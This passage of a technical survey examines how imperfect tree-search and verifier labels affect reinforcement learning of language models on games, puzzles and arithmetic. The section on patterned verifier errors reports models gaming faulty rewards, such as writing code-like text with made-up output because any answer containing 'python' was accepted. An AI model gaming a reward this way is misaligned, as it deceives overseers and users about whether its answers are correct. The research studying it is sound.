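MCTS corrects this error as it builds its tree. After a few simulations in which the block works well for the first player, it runs more simulations through that reply, and the estimate for the corner move falls. But with 100 simulations and six possible moves, each move gets about 17 simulations, and each of the first player's five replies gets about three, so the search has barely begun to favor the block. At that stage it would label a losing corner best about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice.

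Noise alone should slow learning, not reverse it. In the position after the centre opening, each drawing reply would earn the reward about 19% of the time and each losing reply about 6%, so training on those labels would still push the model in the right direction on average. For a model to end up worse than it started, either the labels must favour bad moves in enough positions, or the updates must damage the model more generally. The labels do favour bad moves in the position with the opposite corners, and the fall in reasoning scores may be a sign of more general damage. The published returns are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

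Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that training taught the model to copy a weaker player. VPR works much like imitation of the moves the oracle accepts, so a model trained with it should drift toward the oracle's style of play. The untrained model already won or drew about two thirds of its games. The explanation would hold if a player that always followed the 100-simulation search lost half of its games against the same opponent. Having that search play the opponent directly would test this and would take very little compute.

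The Monte Carlo process reward also judges a move by the results of simulated games, but the model itself plays them. It improved the return from −0.31 to −0.11 when the model moved first and from −0.35 to −0.20 when it moved second. The quality of the simulated play may therefore matter as much as the number of games, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

### One reward among nine equal moves

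A larger search budget does not remove every error. All nine openings in Tic-Tac-Toe are equally good, but unless the program treats nearly equal estimates as ties, it rewards one and marks the other eight wrong, however long it searches. This too is an inference from the scoring rule, since the paper does not report how many openings the program rewards.

If a learner chose its opening move from the nine squares with equal probability, eight of the nine moves would carry a wrong label, an oracle error rate of 89% in that position. The rate would be the same at 100 simulations and at 10,000. But it does depend on the learner, since one that always opened with the move the search prefers would never receive a wrong label there.

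The search budget does affect how consistent the labels are. Under random play, the first player averages 0.50 after opening in the centre, 0.34 after a corner and 0.20 after an edge. When 100 simulations are split evenly among the openings, the centre scores highest only 29% of the time. With 1,000 simulations it does so 77% of the time, and with 10,000 nearly always. The strong oracle therefore consistently rewards the learner for opening in the centre, which is a good way to play, while the weak oracle may reward a corner opening in one game but not in the next.

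Neither case does harm on the first move, because every opening leads to a draw with perfect play. The harm comes in later positions, where a sound move that the search ranks second gets the same 0 as a move that loses at once. The consistent label also narrows training. Once the model always opens in the centre, it no longer sees the positions that follow other openings when it moves first.

One remedy is to accept every move whose estimate is close to the best one, but the margin is hard to choose. In averages over random games, the best and worst openings differ by 0.30 although they are equally good, while the drawing and losing replies to the centre differ by only 0.14. A margin wide enough to accept all the openings would also accept the losing replies. Deeper search pulls such estimates toward their true values, so a larger budget makes a margin safer but also less necessary.

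Tic-Tac-Toe does not require estimation, because only 5,478 positions can arise in play and a program can solve all of them exactly in a moment. MCTS was useful in the experiment because its strength can be adjusted. The problem of equal moves becomes serious in games such as chess and Go, where many moves may be equally good and no program can establish which.

### Small budgets in AlphaZero-style training

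Researchers studied reduced search budgets well before anyone used search to grade language models. In AlphaZero and similar systems, the network also guides the search, so a weak search affects training differently.

AlphaZero's network learns to match the share of search simulations that went to each action. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) argues that these shares are a poor target when simulations are few. If a search runs five simulations in a game with 18 actions, each share must be a multiple of one fifth, and at least 13 actions get no visits, so the search gives no information about whether any of them is good. If the last simulation finds an excellent action, the search's estimate of that action's value changes at once, but the action's share hardly changes.

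They also work out what the shares approximate. As the search goes on, the shares approach the distribution $\bar{\pi}$ that solves

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{y}\; \Big[ \sum_a q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta, y) \Big], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{k+N}.$$

Here $q(a)$ is the search's value estimate for action $a$, $\pi_\theta$ is the network's current policy, $k$ is the number of actions, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term rewards actions with high estimates. The second penalises departures from the current policy, with weight $\lambda_N$. With nine actions, $\lambda_N$ falls from $0.092c$ at 100 simulations to $0.010c$ at 10,000, so the search's estimates can move the policy further when there are more simulations.

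VPR gives the move with the highest estimate the full reward whether that estimate rests on 11 games or 1,111, and its search does not take into account what the learner would have played. Training does penalise drift from a reference copy of the model, but the strength of that penalty does not depend on the search budget. It would be sensible to shrink the reward when the estimates for the top moves are within each other's margin of error, though this seems unnecessary when the solver is exact.

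Grill and colleagues tested their idea by computing $\bar{\pi}$ exactly and using it in place of the shares, both for training and inside the search. They used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game instead of being given the rules. On the video game Ms Pacman, with eight training runs per setting, the new version and the original performed about equally well at 50 simulations per move. At five simulations both did worse, but the new version learned faster and reached a clearly higher score. The difference had mostly disappeared by 24 simulations. At the small budget, most of the gain came from the better training target, so the search contained more useful information than the visit counts showed.

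Their analysis also helps locate the fault in the Tic-Tac-Toe experiment. If $\bar{\pi}$ is held constant, the gap between the shares and $\bar{\pi}$ is at most $(k-1)/(k+N)$ for any action. That is 0.74 for 18 actions and five simulations, but only 0.07 for nine actions and 100 simulations, so rounding is a minor problem in Tic-Tac-Toe at that budget. The bound covers only the counts, though, and holds even if the values $q$ are wrong. VPR takes its label directly from those values, so errors in them carry over into the reward.

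### Can a search run for too long?

More search helped at every step in Tic-Tac-Toe, but this is not a general rule. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero with different search budgets on eight tasks: Sokoban, nine-by-nine Go, three Atari-style games and three simulated robots. They ran ten training runs per setting, or five for Go, then measured how well the network performed without search. They used a training target suited to small budgets, so coarse visit counts do not explain their results.

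Larger search budgets improved the network overall, but in many tasks the largest budgets did harm and an intermediate one produced the best player. Two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms Pacman well. Search depth also mattered less than one might expect. When Hamrick and colleagues kept the number of simulations fixed but limited the search to two moves ahead, the network still reached reasonable strength in Sokoban and Go.

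Such small searches work because MuZero uses a network to suggest which moves to try and to estimate the value of each position at the edge of the tree, rather than playing simulated games out at random. The 100-simulation oracle in the VPR experiment seems to have had no comparable guidance. Two simulations with a well-trained network can be more informative than 100 without one, so it is risky to reuse a search budget from AlphaZero-style work for a plain MCTS grader.

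The learned network also explains how search can lower scores. MuZero's learned model of the game is only approximate, and its errors build up as the search looks further ahead. When Hamrick and colleagues tested already trained agents with up to 625 simulations per move, the median score fell about 5 percentage points below that at the normal budget. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator generally helped but did not remove the problem. On unfamiliar mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, scores began to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the simulator. The simulator's rules were exact, so the remaining errors came from the network's judgements of positions and moves.

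One of their experiments resembles the failure in Tic-Tac-Toe. At test time, they replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which ignores the network's suggestions and looks at every move. In Sokoban, where the agent has five actions, five steps of this search examine each action once and then choose the one with the highest estimated value. The agent played much worse than with no search, even when the search used the true simulator. The value network had seen little of the moves that the policy rarely makes, so its estimates for them were often wrong, and choosing the highest estimate favored moves it had overrated. A short search with a poor evaluation can thus play worse than the policy it is meant to improve. The 100-simulation grader had a similar weakness, but its mistakes went into the model's training instead of affecting a single game.

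Limited computing time is another reason to prefer a moderate search budget, because an agent that searches longer before each move completes fewer moves in the same time and so has less experience to learn from. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (Moerland et al., 2020) studied how an agent should divide its time between searching and learning, and found that intermediate search budgets did best.

A larger search budget has little downside in the Tic-Tac-Toe experiment. The rules are known exactly, so there is no learned model whose errors could build up. The search is also short, since 10,000 simulated games contain at most 90,000 moves, and generating the language model's text usually takes far longer. In a game that takes more computation to simulate, the benefit of a larger budget would have to be weighed against the extra computing time. A practitioner could then run fewer simulations where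 one move is clearly ahead and more where the leading estimates are close.

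## Do random errors and systematic errors in the oracle do the same harm?

Random errors mostly slow learning down, while systematic errors can teach the model to play badly. A random error is independent of the position and the move, so the same move may get the right label next time. A systematic error depends on the position or the move and recurs whenever they do. Two oracles that mislabel the same share of moves can therefore train very different players. The theory in the VPR paper bounds the damage by the error rate alone, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of error.

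### A bound on the error in one update

Let $V^*(s,a)$ be the correct label for action $a$ in state $s$, 1 for a move in the oracle action set and 0 for any other, and let $\hat V(s,a)$ be the label from an imperfect oracle. The oracle error rate, $\bar\epsilon$, is the share of the learner's state-action pairs on which the two differ. Training follows the gradient

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)\big], \qquad \phi(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

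where $\phi$ is the change in the model's parameters that most increases the probability of the action. Suppose $\phi$ is never longer than some number $G$. Yuan and colleagues show that the gradient from the imperfect oracle, $\hat g$, then differs from the correct gradient, $g^*$, by at most $G\bar\epsilon$. The proof takes three steps:

1. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives $\hat g - g^* = \mathbb{E}[(\hat V - V^*)\,\phi]$.
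2. The length of an average is at most the average length, so $\|\hat g - g^*\| \le \mathbb{E}[\,|\hat V - V^*|\,\|\phi\|\,]$.
3. Since both labels are 0 or 1, $|\hat V - V^*|$ is 1 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere. Replacing $\|\phi\|$ by its maximum gives $\|\hat g - g^*\| \le G\bar\epsilon$.

The proof holds the distribution of states fixed, but in real training, a wrong label changes the policy, and the policy changes which boards come up next. The proof also requires binary labels. The revised VPR reward runs from −1 to +1, so one wrong label can be off by 2 and the bound could double. Finally, the bound applies to an average over turns, and summing over the turns of an episode instead can introduce a factor that grows with the episode's length.

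The bound limits the error in a single update and does not predict how well the trained model will play. In the revised paper, Yuan and colleagues explicitly deny that performance must fall in proportion to the error rate. They also note that an oracle comes close to the bound only when its wrong labels all push the parameters in the same direction. Both random and systematic errors can do this, but random flips at a rate below one half only shorten the correct update, while systematic errors can turn it toward wrong moves.

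### Random flips shrink the signal

Suppose each label flips independently with probability $p$. A move with the correct label $r$ keeps it with probability $1-p$ and gets the opposite label, $1-r$, with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(1-r) = p + (1-2p)\,r.$$

A good move now averages $1-p$ and a bad one $p$, so the good move still scores higher as long as $p$ is below one half. The constant $p$ has no effect on the average update, for the same reason that a baseline has none. What remains is

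$$\hat g = (1-2p)\,g^*.$$

The expected update is shorter but still points in exactly the right direction. If the random variation in an update stays about the same, training needs roughly $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many samples to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

| Labels flipped | Average reward, good move | Average reward, bad move | Gap | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1× |
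| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8× |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25× |

Randomly flipping 40% of the labels shrinks the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect behavior to a fifth of its original size. Training could still recover the right policy, but it would need 25 times as much data, which may be impractical.

### The same error rate in fixed positions

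An oracle can also have a 10% error rate because it always prefers the wrong move in 10% of positions and is right in the rest. More data no longer helps, because every additional sample from an affected position pushes the model further toward the wrong move. If a game has five decisions and each has an independent 10% chance of falling in such a position, the chance that the model finishes the game without making an error the oracle taught it is $0.9^5$, or 59%. With twenty decisions, it is 12%. If the same 10% of errors were scattered at random, a learner with enough data could choose correctly every time.

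This calculation assumes that the model learns each position separately, but a network shares its parameters across positions, which can reduce the effect. In the extreme case, a single parameter controls how often the model plays the right move everywhere, and its average update is proportional to $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, the same as with 10% random flips. So the harm depends on whether the model can distinguish the badly graded positions from the rest. The model can learn to misplay a recognisable type of position that the oracle misjudges, but if the misjudged positions have nothing in common, the wrong labels may act as noise, at least until the model has seen the same positions often enough to memorise them.

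### Where learning reverses

Equal flip rates are a special case. A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one, and the two rates can be far apart. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them in Youden's index, a measure from medical testing. It is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

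$$Y = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP},$$

where $\delta_{FN}$ and $\delta_{FP}$ are the false-negative and false-positive rates. With symmetric flips, $Y$ equals $1-2p$.

Their model of GRPO follows $b$, the probability of a wrong answer to a given prompt, during training at learning rate $\eta$:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{Y}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $Y$ can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning. When $Y$ is positive, wrong answers disappear over time, and noise affects only how fast this happens. When $Y$ is zero, nothing changes on average, and when it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In an experiment that trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with artificial noise, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $Y$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

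The fraction $Y/\sigma$ is also the difference between the average advantage of a correct answer and that of a wrong one. It shows that false positives and false negatives matter at different stages of training. The table gives its value for a model that is right 5% of the time and for one that is right 95% of the time.

| Share of answers that are correct | Perfect verifier | 10% false positives | 10% false negatives |
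|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

For the weak model, a 10% false-positive rate produces 9.5 undeserved rewards for every 5 deserved ones and nearly halves the advantage gap, while the same rate of false negatives does very little harm. For the strong model, false negatives do more harm than false positives, because most of its recorded failures are verifier mistakes. Rad and colleagues similarly find that, at the end of training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ when the verifier makes only false positives, but in proportion to $1/t$ as soon as it also makes false negatives. A tree search tends to reward only one of several equally good moves, which makes its rejection of the others false negatives, so by this account the harm should grow as the learner improves.

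The theory assumes that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally likely to earn a false reward. This holds for artificial reward flips, but it's the assumption most likely to fail with a real search.

### Flipped labels in Sokoban

In the revised VPR paper, Yuan and colleagues tested random errors by training the model on Sokoban again while flipping a fixed share of the oracle's labels.

| Training | Boards solved |
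|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| VPR, clean labels | 28.4% |
| VPR, 20% of labels flipped | 14.6% |
| VPR, 40% of labels flipped | 16.8% |

Both noisy runs ended well above the untrained model, as the algebra predicts for flip rates below one half. They also scored slightly higher than the 12.2% from GRPO with an outcome reward. But with 20% of labels flipped, the model kept only 41% of the improvement that clean labels gave it.

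Training with 40% flips did no worse than with 20%, although it should leave only a third as much signal. The 2.2-point difference is about one standard error for tests of 500 games each, so the order means little, but the expected drop is still missing. Each setting seems to rest on a single trained model, so an unlucky training run at 20% could have hidden the trend.

VPR's state groups may make noise more harmful. With clean labels, training skips a position if all four candidate moves earn the same reward. If labels are treated as either right or wrong, flipping 20% of them makes the four labels differ in 59% of those groups, and flipping 40% does so in 84%. Training then makes some moves more likely and others less likely for no reason. These changes cancel on average, but a run of about 100 updates gives them limited time to do so. It's therefore unclear whether the noisy runs had reached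 a lower ceiling or were just learning more slowly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Lv and colleagues in which training tolerated 40% flipped labels with little loss, which would fit a delay.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, cutting the search to 100 simulations left the model playing worse than before training, which 40% random flips did not do in Sokoban. One hypothesis is that the short search made systematic errors, and the simplified calculation for Tic-Tac-Toe suggests how. In the position after a centre opening, the index $Y$ is about +0.13, so learning should be slow but in the right direction. In the position with two opposite corners, it is about −0.08, so training should push the model toward the losing moves. The oracle is inconsistent in both positions, since a repeated search could give a different answer. The direction of training depends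 on whether the bad move receives more reward on average.

This remains a hypothesis. The two experiments used different games, rewards and ways of grouping moves. The error rate of the 100-simulation search on the learner's own moves is also unknown. If that rate was above one half, even random errors could have reversed the learning.

### Errors with a pattern

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly, though on arithmetic rather than games. Their models added and subtracted three to six decimal numbers per problem. The researchers took an exact checker and introduced errors into it, some random and some tied to a feature of the response. They trained the models for 500 steps with DAPO, the GRPO variant that CAST also builds on. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new problems.

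| Errors in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
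| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors at a rate of 50% lowered Qwen's score by only a few points. Systematic false negatives also did little harm, because the model could change its formatting and keep learning. In a harsher test, the verifier rejected every answer it classified as English. Training started with almost no reward, but Qwen recovered by answering in Chinese.

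Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every response earned the reward by about step 50, which left little to learn from. For Qwen, the plateau is even less impressive than it looks, because the untrained version already scored 53.3% when sampled at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often.

The "python" result is a real collapse, because the models wrote code-like text and made up its output rather than just adding the word to a sound calculation. It also breaks the rule that learning proceeds whenever Youden's index is positive. The faulty verifier accepted every correct answer, so its index could never fall below zero, yet accuracy dropped almost to nothing. The rule fails because the false rewards all went to one kind of wrong answer. Early in training, a worked solution in words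 earned the reward about one time in five, while an answer with "python" in it earned the reward every time. Training therefore favoured writing code over the worked solutions that could have led to correct answers.

To predict which errors are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$. It is the average advantage, under the correct verifier, of the responses $S_t$ that contain the pattern:

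$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

A negative conditional advantage means that responses with the pattern tend to be worse than their peers. The researchers trained separate models with verifiers that wrongly accepted various three-word phrases. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it drove accuracy down to 2%. The phrase "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It disappeared before it could do harm, and accuracy reached 89%. With "to the result", which was common and had a positive conditional advantage of 0.27, accuracy settled at 68%.

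A verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how well the model will perform afterward. In one experiment, researchers halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. The verifier made fewer errors, but the models did worse, particularly OLMo, probably because they learned from the one-sided reward to aim too high or too low. A search that overrates one type of move would also err to one side.

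Partly random errors did less harm. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% it was close to normal. This is mildly reassuring for tree search, whose mistakes vary from one run to the next. The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the researchers deliberately introduced these errors, in single-answer problems with an outcome reward. No one has yet run the same comparison with a search that grades individual moves.

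### Correcting for a noisy verifier

If the error rates are known, a simple formula can undo random errors on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \delta_{FP}}{1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}}.$$

The backward correction adjusts rewards using both error rates. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers, which the verifier accepts 80% of the time, then average 1, and wrong answers average 0. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\delta_{FN}$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\delta_{FN}$ and rejected ones a weight of $\delta_{FN} - 1$, so correct answers average zero and wrong ones average below zero.

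Cai and colleagues explain that GRPO's normalization would cancel the backward correction. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO removes both changes by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They therefore leave out the division. Their default method still subtracts the average reward of the other responses, which removes the shift, so the backward correction only changes the step size.

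That makes their most dramatic result hard to interpret. In one test, the verifier rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics tests before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. Youden's index was at least 0.35 for every format, so the drop below the untrained model's score is more evidence that patterned errors can do harm even when the index is positive. The recovery is harder to explain, because neither correction took the format into account. Some of it may come from the change in normalisation, and a run with uncorrected rewards and the same fixed scale would show how much.

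The gains were smaller with errors that arose naturally. Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and had a small language model review some of the answers the checker rejected, to keep a running estimate of the false-negative rate. Combined with the forward correction, this raised the same Qwen model's average score from 31.6% to 33.7%, and three other models gained 1.4 to 2.4 points. All four models did worse with a language model as the only judge than with the rule-based checker. Trained with only the language model judge, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6% to 8.7%.

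A formula of this kind cannot repair an oracle that prefers the wrong move in particular positions, because a constant correction leaves the order of the moves unchanged. Better labels can repair such an oracle. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with the exact one, and using the exact verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

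A tree-search oracle could follow the same plan by running a deep search on some updates and a short one on the rest. With 10,000 simulations on every tenth update and 100 on the others, the average is 1,090 per judgement, which takes about as much compute as using 1,000 throughout. In Tic-Tac-Toe, 1,000 simulations already gave most of the benefit, so the mixture would have to do better than that to be worth using. If the short search causes a collapse that can only be prevented by a deep search on every second update, the average rises to 5,050.

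## What can stand in for a solver when none exists?

Correcting a weak search with a stronger one works only if a stronger one exists. No program can compute the cost-to-go for a customer-service call or a household chore, and even a well-defined puzzle can be too large to solve. In these cases, researchers have estimated how good a move is by letting the learner play on from it, training a network to judge positions, or consulting a stronger language model.

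### Letting the learner play on

The simplest estimate comes from the learner's own results. From a state $s$, the model plays $K$ continuations, called rollouts, to the end of the game. The share that succeed is the estimated value of the state, and the reward for a move is the change in that value:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{\text{successful rollouts}}{K}, \qquad r_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

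Estimating the chance of success from the model's own rollouts requires only a test for success and a way to restart the game from any position. An advantage over an exact solver is that rollouts measure the model's own chance of success. A solver always ranks the shortest Sokoban solution highest, while rollouts give a higher score to whichever route the model completes more often.

The first version of the VPR paper included a baseline of this kind. Yuan and colleagues ran 100 rollouts from each position, with the model answering without first reasoning in writing. The table shows the percentage of games won after training.

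| Game | Before training | Outcome reward | Rollout reward | VPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 3.9 | 48.4 | 34.7 | 56.3 |
| Minesweeper | 0.8 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 10.4 |

In Sudoku, the rollout reward did 14 points worse than a single reward at the end of the game. That gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of test puzzles, whether the test used 128 games or 300. The Minesweeper gap is too small to mean much, and the rollout-trained model had a slightly higher completion rate than the outcome-trained one (78.7% against 77.3%). Rollouts did better in Tic-Tac-Toe, a much shorter game in which the untrained model already avoided defeat most of the time.

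Rollouts become uninformative when the learner rarely succeeds. Suppose a bad move halves the learner's chance of success, from $p$ to $q = p/2$. The standard error of the measured drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{K}}.$$

The table compares this noise with the true drop, in percentage points.

| Chance of success, before and after | True drop | Noise with 3 rollouts | Noise with 100 rollouts | Chance that 3 rollouts before the move all fail |
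|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 30% | 30 | 39 | 6.7 | 6% |
| 20% → 10% | 10 | 29 | 5.0 | 51% |
| 5% → 2.5% | 2.5 | 15 | 2.7 | 86% |
| 1% → 0.5% | 0.5 | 7 | 1.2 | 97% |

When the chance of success is 60%, 100 rollouts measure the drop from a bad move well. When it is 5%, the noise with 100 rollouts is as large as the drop, and with three rollouts it is about six times as large. About 80% of the time, all three rollouts fail both before and after the move, in which case the bad move gets a reward of exactly 0, as most good moves would.

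The revised paper used VinePPO, a version of PPO that replaces the critic network with rollouts, and ran three rollouts from each position. The model solved 5.2% of Sokoban boards before training and 6.8% after, and it solved no Sudoku puzzles before or after. At a 5.2% success rate, all three rollouts from a typical opening position would fail about 85% of the time, so it's not surprising that the model learned little.

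More rollouts would help, but detecting a difference of one percentage point at around 5% success, with a standard error of half a point, would take about 4,000 from each position. Even 100 per position is a lot in a long game. Grading one attempt at a Sudoku with 40 blanks could then require 82,000 extra model responses, whereas the exact oracle requires none.

A mistake in Sudoku also ends the useful feedback. Once the model enters a wrong digit that it can't replace, every later rollout fails, so later digits earn 0 whether they are right or wrong. VPR's original oracle compared each digit with the finished grid, so it could still reward correct digits after a mistake.

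GRPO with an outcome reward also needs successes, yet it reached 29% on Sudoku in the revised paper, possibly because its training signal is larger. Over a successful attempt, the changes in estimated value add up to at most 1, and most of the increase comes near the end. When only one of eight attempts succeeds, GRPO gives every move in that attempt an advantage of +2.65. An implementation that rescales the rollout rewards would narrow this difference, so the size of the signal may be only part of the explanation.

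Positions near the end of a puzzle are easier to evaluate. A model that gets each digit right 92% of the time would fill 40 blanks correctly in about 4% of attempts, but five blanks in about 66%. Training on nearly finished puzzles first might make rollouts informative, and training could then start from earlier positions as the model improves.

### A value network trained by practice

A value network learns from many games to estimate the value of a new position in one calculation, so it doesn't need new rollouts from every position. Wang and colleagues tested this on Rush Hour by replacing CAST's exact distances with estimates from a small network trained without those distances.

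The network learned in three stages:

1. It practised on 8,000 training puzzles for three million steps, earning 1 for a solution and losing 0.01 for each move. From this experience, it learned to predict the future reward from each legal move, a method called Q-learning. The value of a position is the prediction for its best move.
2. It learned to reproduce the values it would get by looking one move ahead with its own estimates.
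3. It repeated the second stage with an added penalty of 0.05 for each occupied cell between the red car and the exit.

CAST then scored each of the language model's moves as twice the change in the network's value. Solved boards had a fixed high value, so a winning move always earned a positive score.

Over three runs, the language model trained with these estimates stayed close to the one trained with exact distances in validation success and ended slightly below it. It finished above all the trained baselines and, unlike DAPO and GSPO, did not decline late in training.

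This result is better than the required precision would suggest. With the first-stage reward and the network's discount factor of 0.99, a perfect player's value is about 0.82 ten moves from a solution and 0.84 nine moves away. Opposite errors of 0.01 could make the two estimates equal and hide the progress. But if the network overrates both positions by the same amount, the difference between them stays correct. Neighbouring boards differ only in one car's position, so their errors may often be similar.

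The path penalty introduces a more systematic error. Clearing one cell in front of the red car raises the value by 0.05, more than two moves' worth of progress in the example above. The network could therefore favour clearing the path even when that makes the solution longer. CAST may tolerate such errors because its reward for winning can offset a bad grade. VPR has no reward for winning, so the same network might do more harm in VPR.

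The experiment still relied partly on a solver, since Wang and colleagues used an exact one to select boards with solutions of suitable length. The path penalty also reflects human knowledge of what makes Rush Hour hard. The chess value network discussed earlier depended on a solver more directly, since it learned from Stockfish's scores. Rush Hour also has a fast simulator with a few simple rules, so millions of practice moves take little compute. Few tasks that language models do for people have such a simulator.

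### Reward models trained on search results

For tasks described in text, a language model can be fine-tuned to grade each step of an attempt. The fine-tuning requires labelled steps, which a search can produce if a program can check the final result.

*AgentPro* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for question answering and household tasks. Its agent, based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, writes a solution step by step, then generates several continuations from each step. A step gets a positive label if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and a negative label otherwise. The algorithm samples separate continuations and does not build a tree, although Deng and colleagues call it Monte Carlo tree search.

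A second language model learns to predict these labels. It then scores several new solutions to each question, and the agent learns to reproduce the one with the highest average score. *AgentPro* reports a 6.32% increase in accuracy over other agent methods on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step labels.

The labelling rule is lenient toward capable models and harsh toward weak ones. If a continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of a positive label from $m$ continuations is

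$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

With three continuations, a good step from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time gets a positive label 14% of the time. A mistake that lowers the model's chance of success from 90% to 60% still gets a positive label 94% of the time. Extra continuations do not fix this second problem, because they make positive labels more common until the label indicates only whether the model could ever succeed from that step.

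Lucky guesses cause further errors. One task in *AgentPro* is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A model guessing among the three answers would be right at least once in three tries about 70% of the time, so even a useless step would usually get a positive label. In Sokoban, by contrast, a model is very unlikely to put every box on a target by luck.

Averaging the step scores also hides serious mistakes. If the grader is certain that 19 steps are good and one is bad, the solution scores 0.9 out of 1, even if the bad step makes success impossible. A 10-step solution with the same kind of mistake scores 0.8, so the longer failure ranks higher.

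*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) kept more of the information from the search by labelling each state with its average result instead of a yes or no. It discarded states that the search had visited too few times to judge reliably. The search built a tree and returned to promising states using an upper-confidence rule like the one described for Hex. The search covered online shopping, household tasks and simulated science experiments.

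The search, like rollouts, needed a model with some initial skill, so Xia and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a quarter of the available expert demonstrations. This model then explored the remaining tasks, and a separate reward model learned to predict the values from the search.

The reward model was used at test time, not to train the agent. The original Llama model, without the expert training, made five complete attempts at each task, and the reward model chose one. This raised the average score on nine tasks from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5, although six of the tasks had not been used to train the reward model. In one of the six, a maze, the score rose from 52 to 80. On formal planning problems, however, choosing among five attempts lowered the score from 37.7 to 33.3. When the reward model instead chose among partial attempts at every step, the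 planning score rose to 41.4 and the average to 63.3.

Xia and colleagues kept the agent fixed because training it on one task had damaged its performance on others. An agent fine-tuned on shopping improved by 4 points there but lost 34 points on household tasks and 44 on science experiments. Using a reward model trained only on shopping to choose among five attempts improved performance by 9 points on shopping, 6 on household tasks and 16 on science experiments. But choosing among finished attempts is easier than training on step scores, because the agent can't adapt to the reward model's mistakes. These results don't show how well the model would work as a training reward.

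Having some search data mattered more than how much there was. The average score was 57.6 with values for about 4,000 states, and it kept rising up to 353,000 states. An untrained language model acting as judge reached 52.1, slightly below the score for a single attempt. That judge had eight billion parameters, so a larger one might have done better.

More search does not necessarily give better answers when a language model guides it. *ReSCALE*, a tree-search method for language models, addresses a failure of AlphaZero-style search, in which accuracy fell as the search budget grew. This happened on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The cause may be that a longer search has more chances to find a line of reasoning that the model overrates, or it may be how the search divides its effort. These results concern search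 at test time, but if the same search supplied training labels, a larger budget could make the labels worse while using more compute.

### A stronger language model as the reference

The revised VPR paper also tests a setting where search is impractical. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model talks with a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change records. Yuan and colleagues replaced the solver with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger language model. They gave this model information about each task that the learner did not have, and graded the learner's actions against its judgement.

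On held-out tasks in the two areas used for training, VPR did better than an outcome reward.

| Area | Outcome reward | VPR |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 34.8% | 46.4% |
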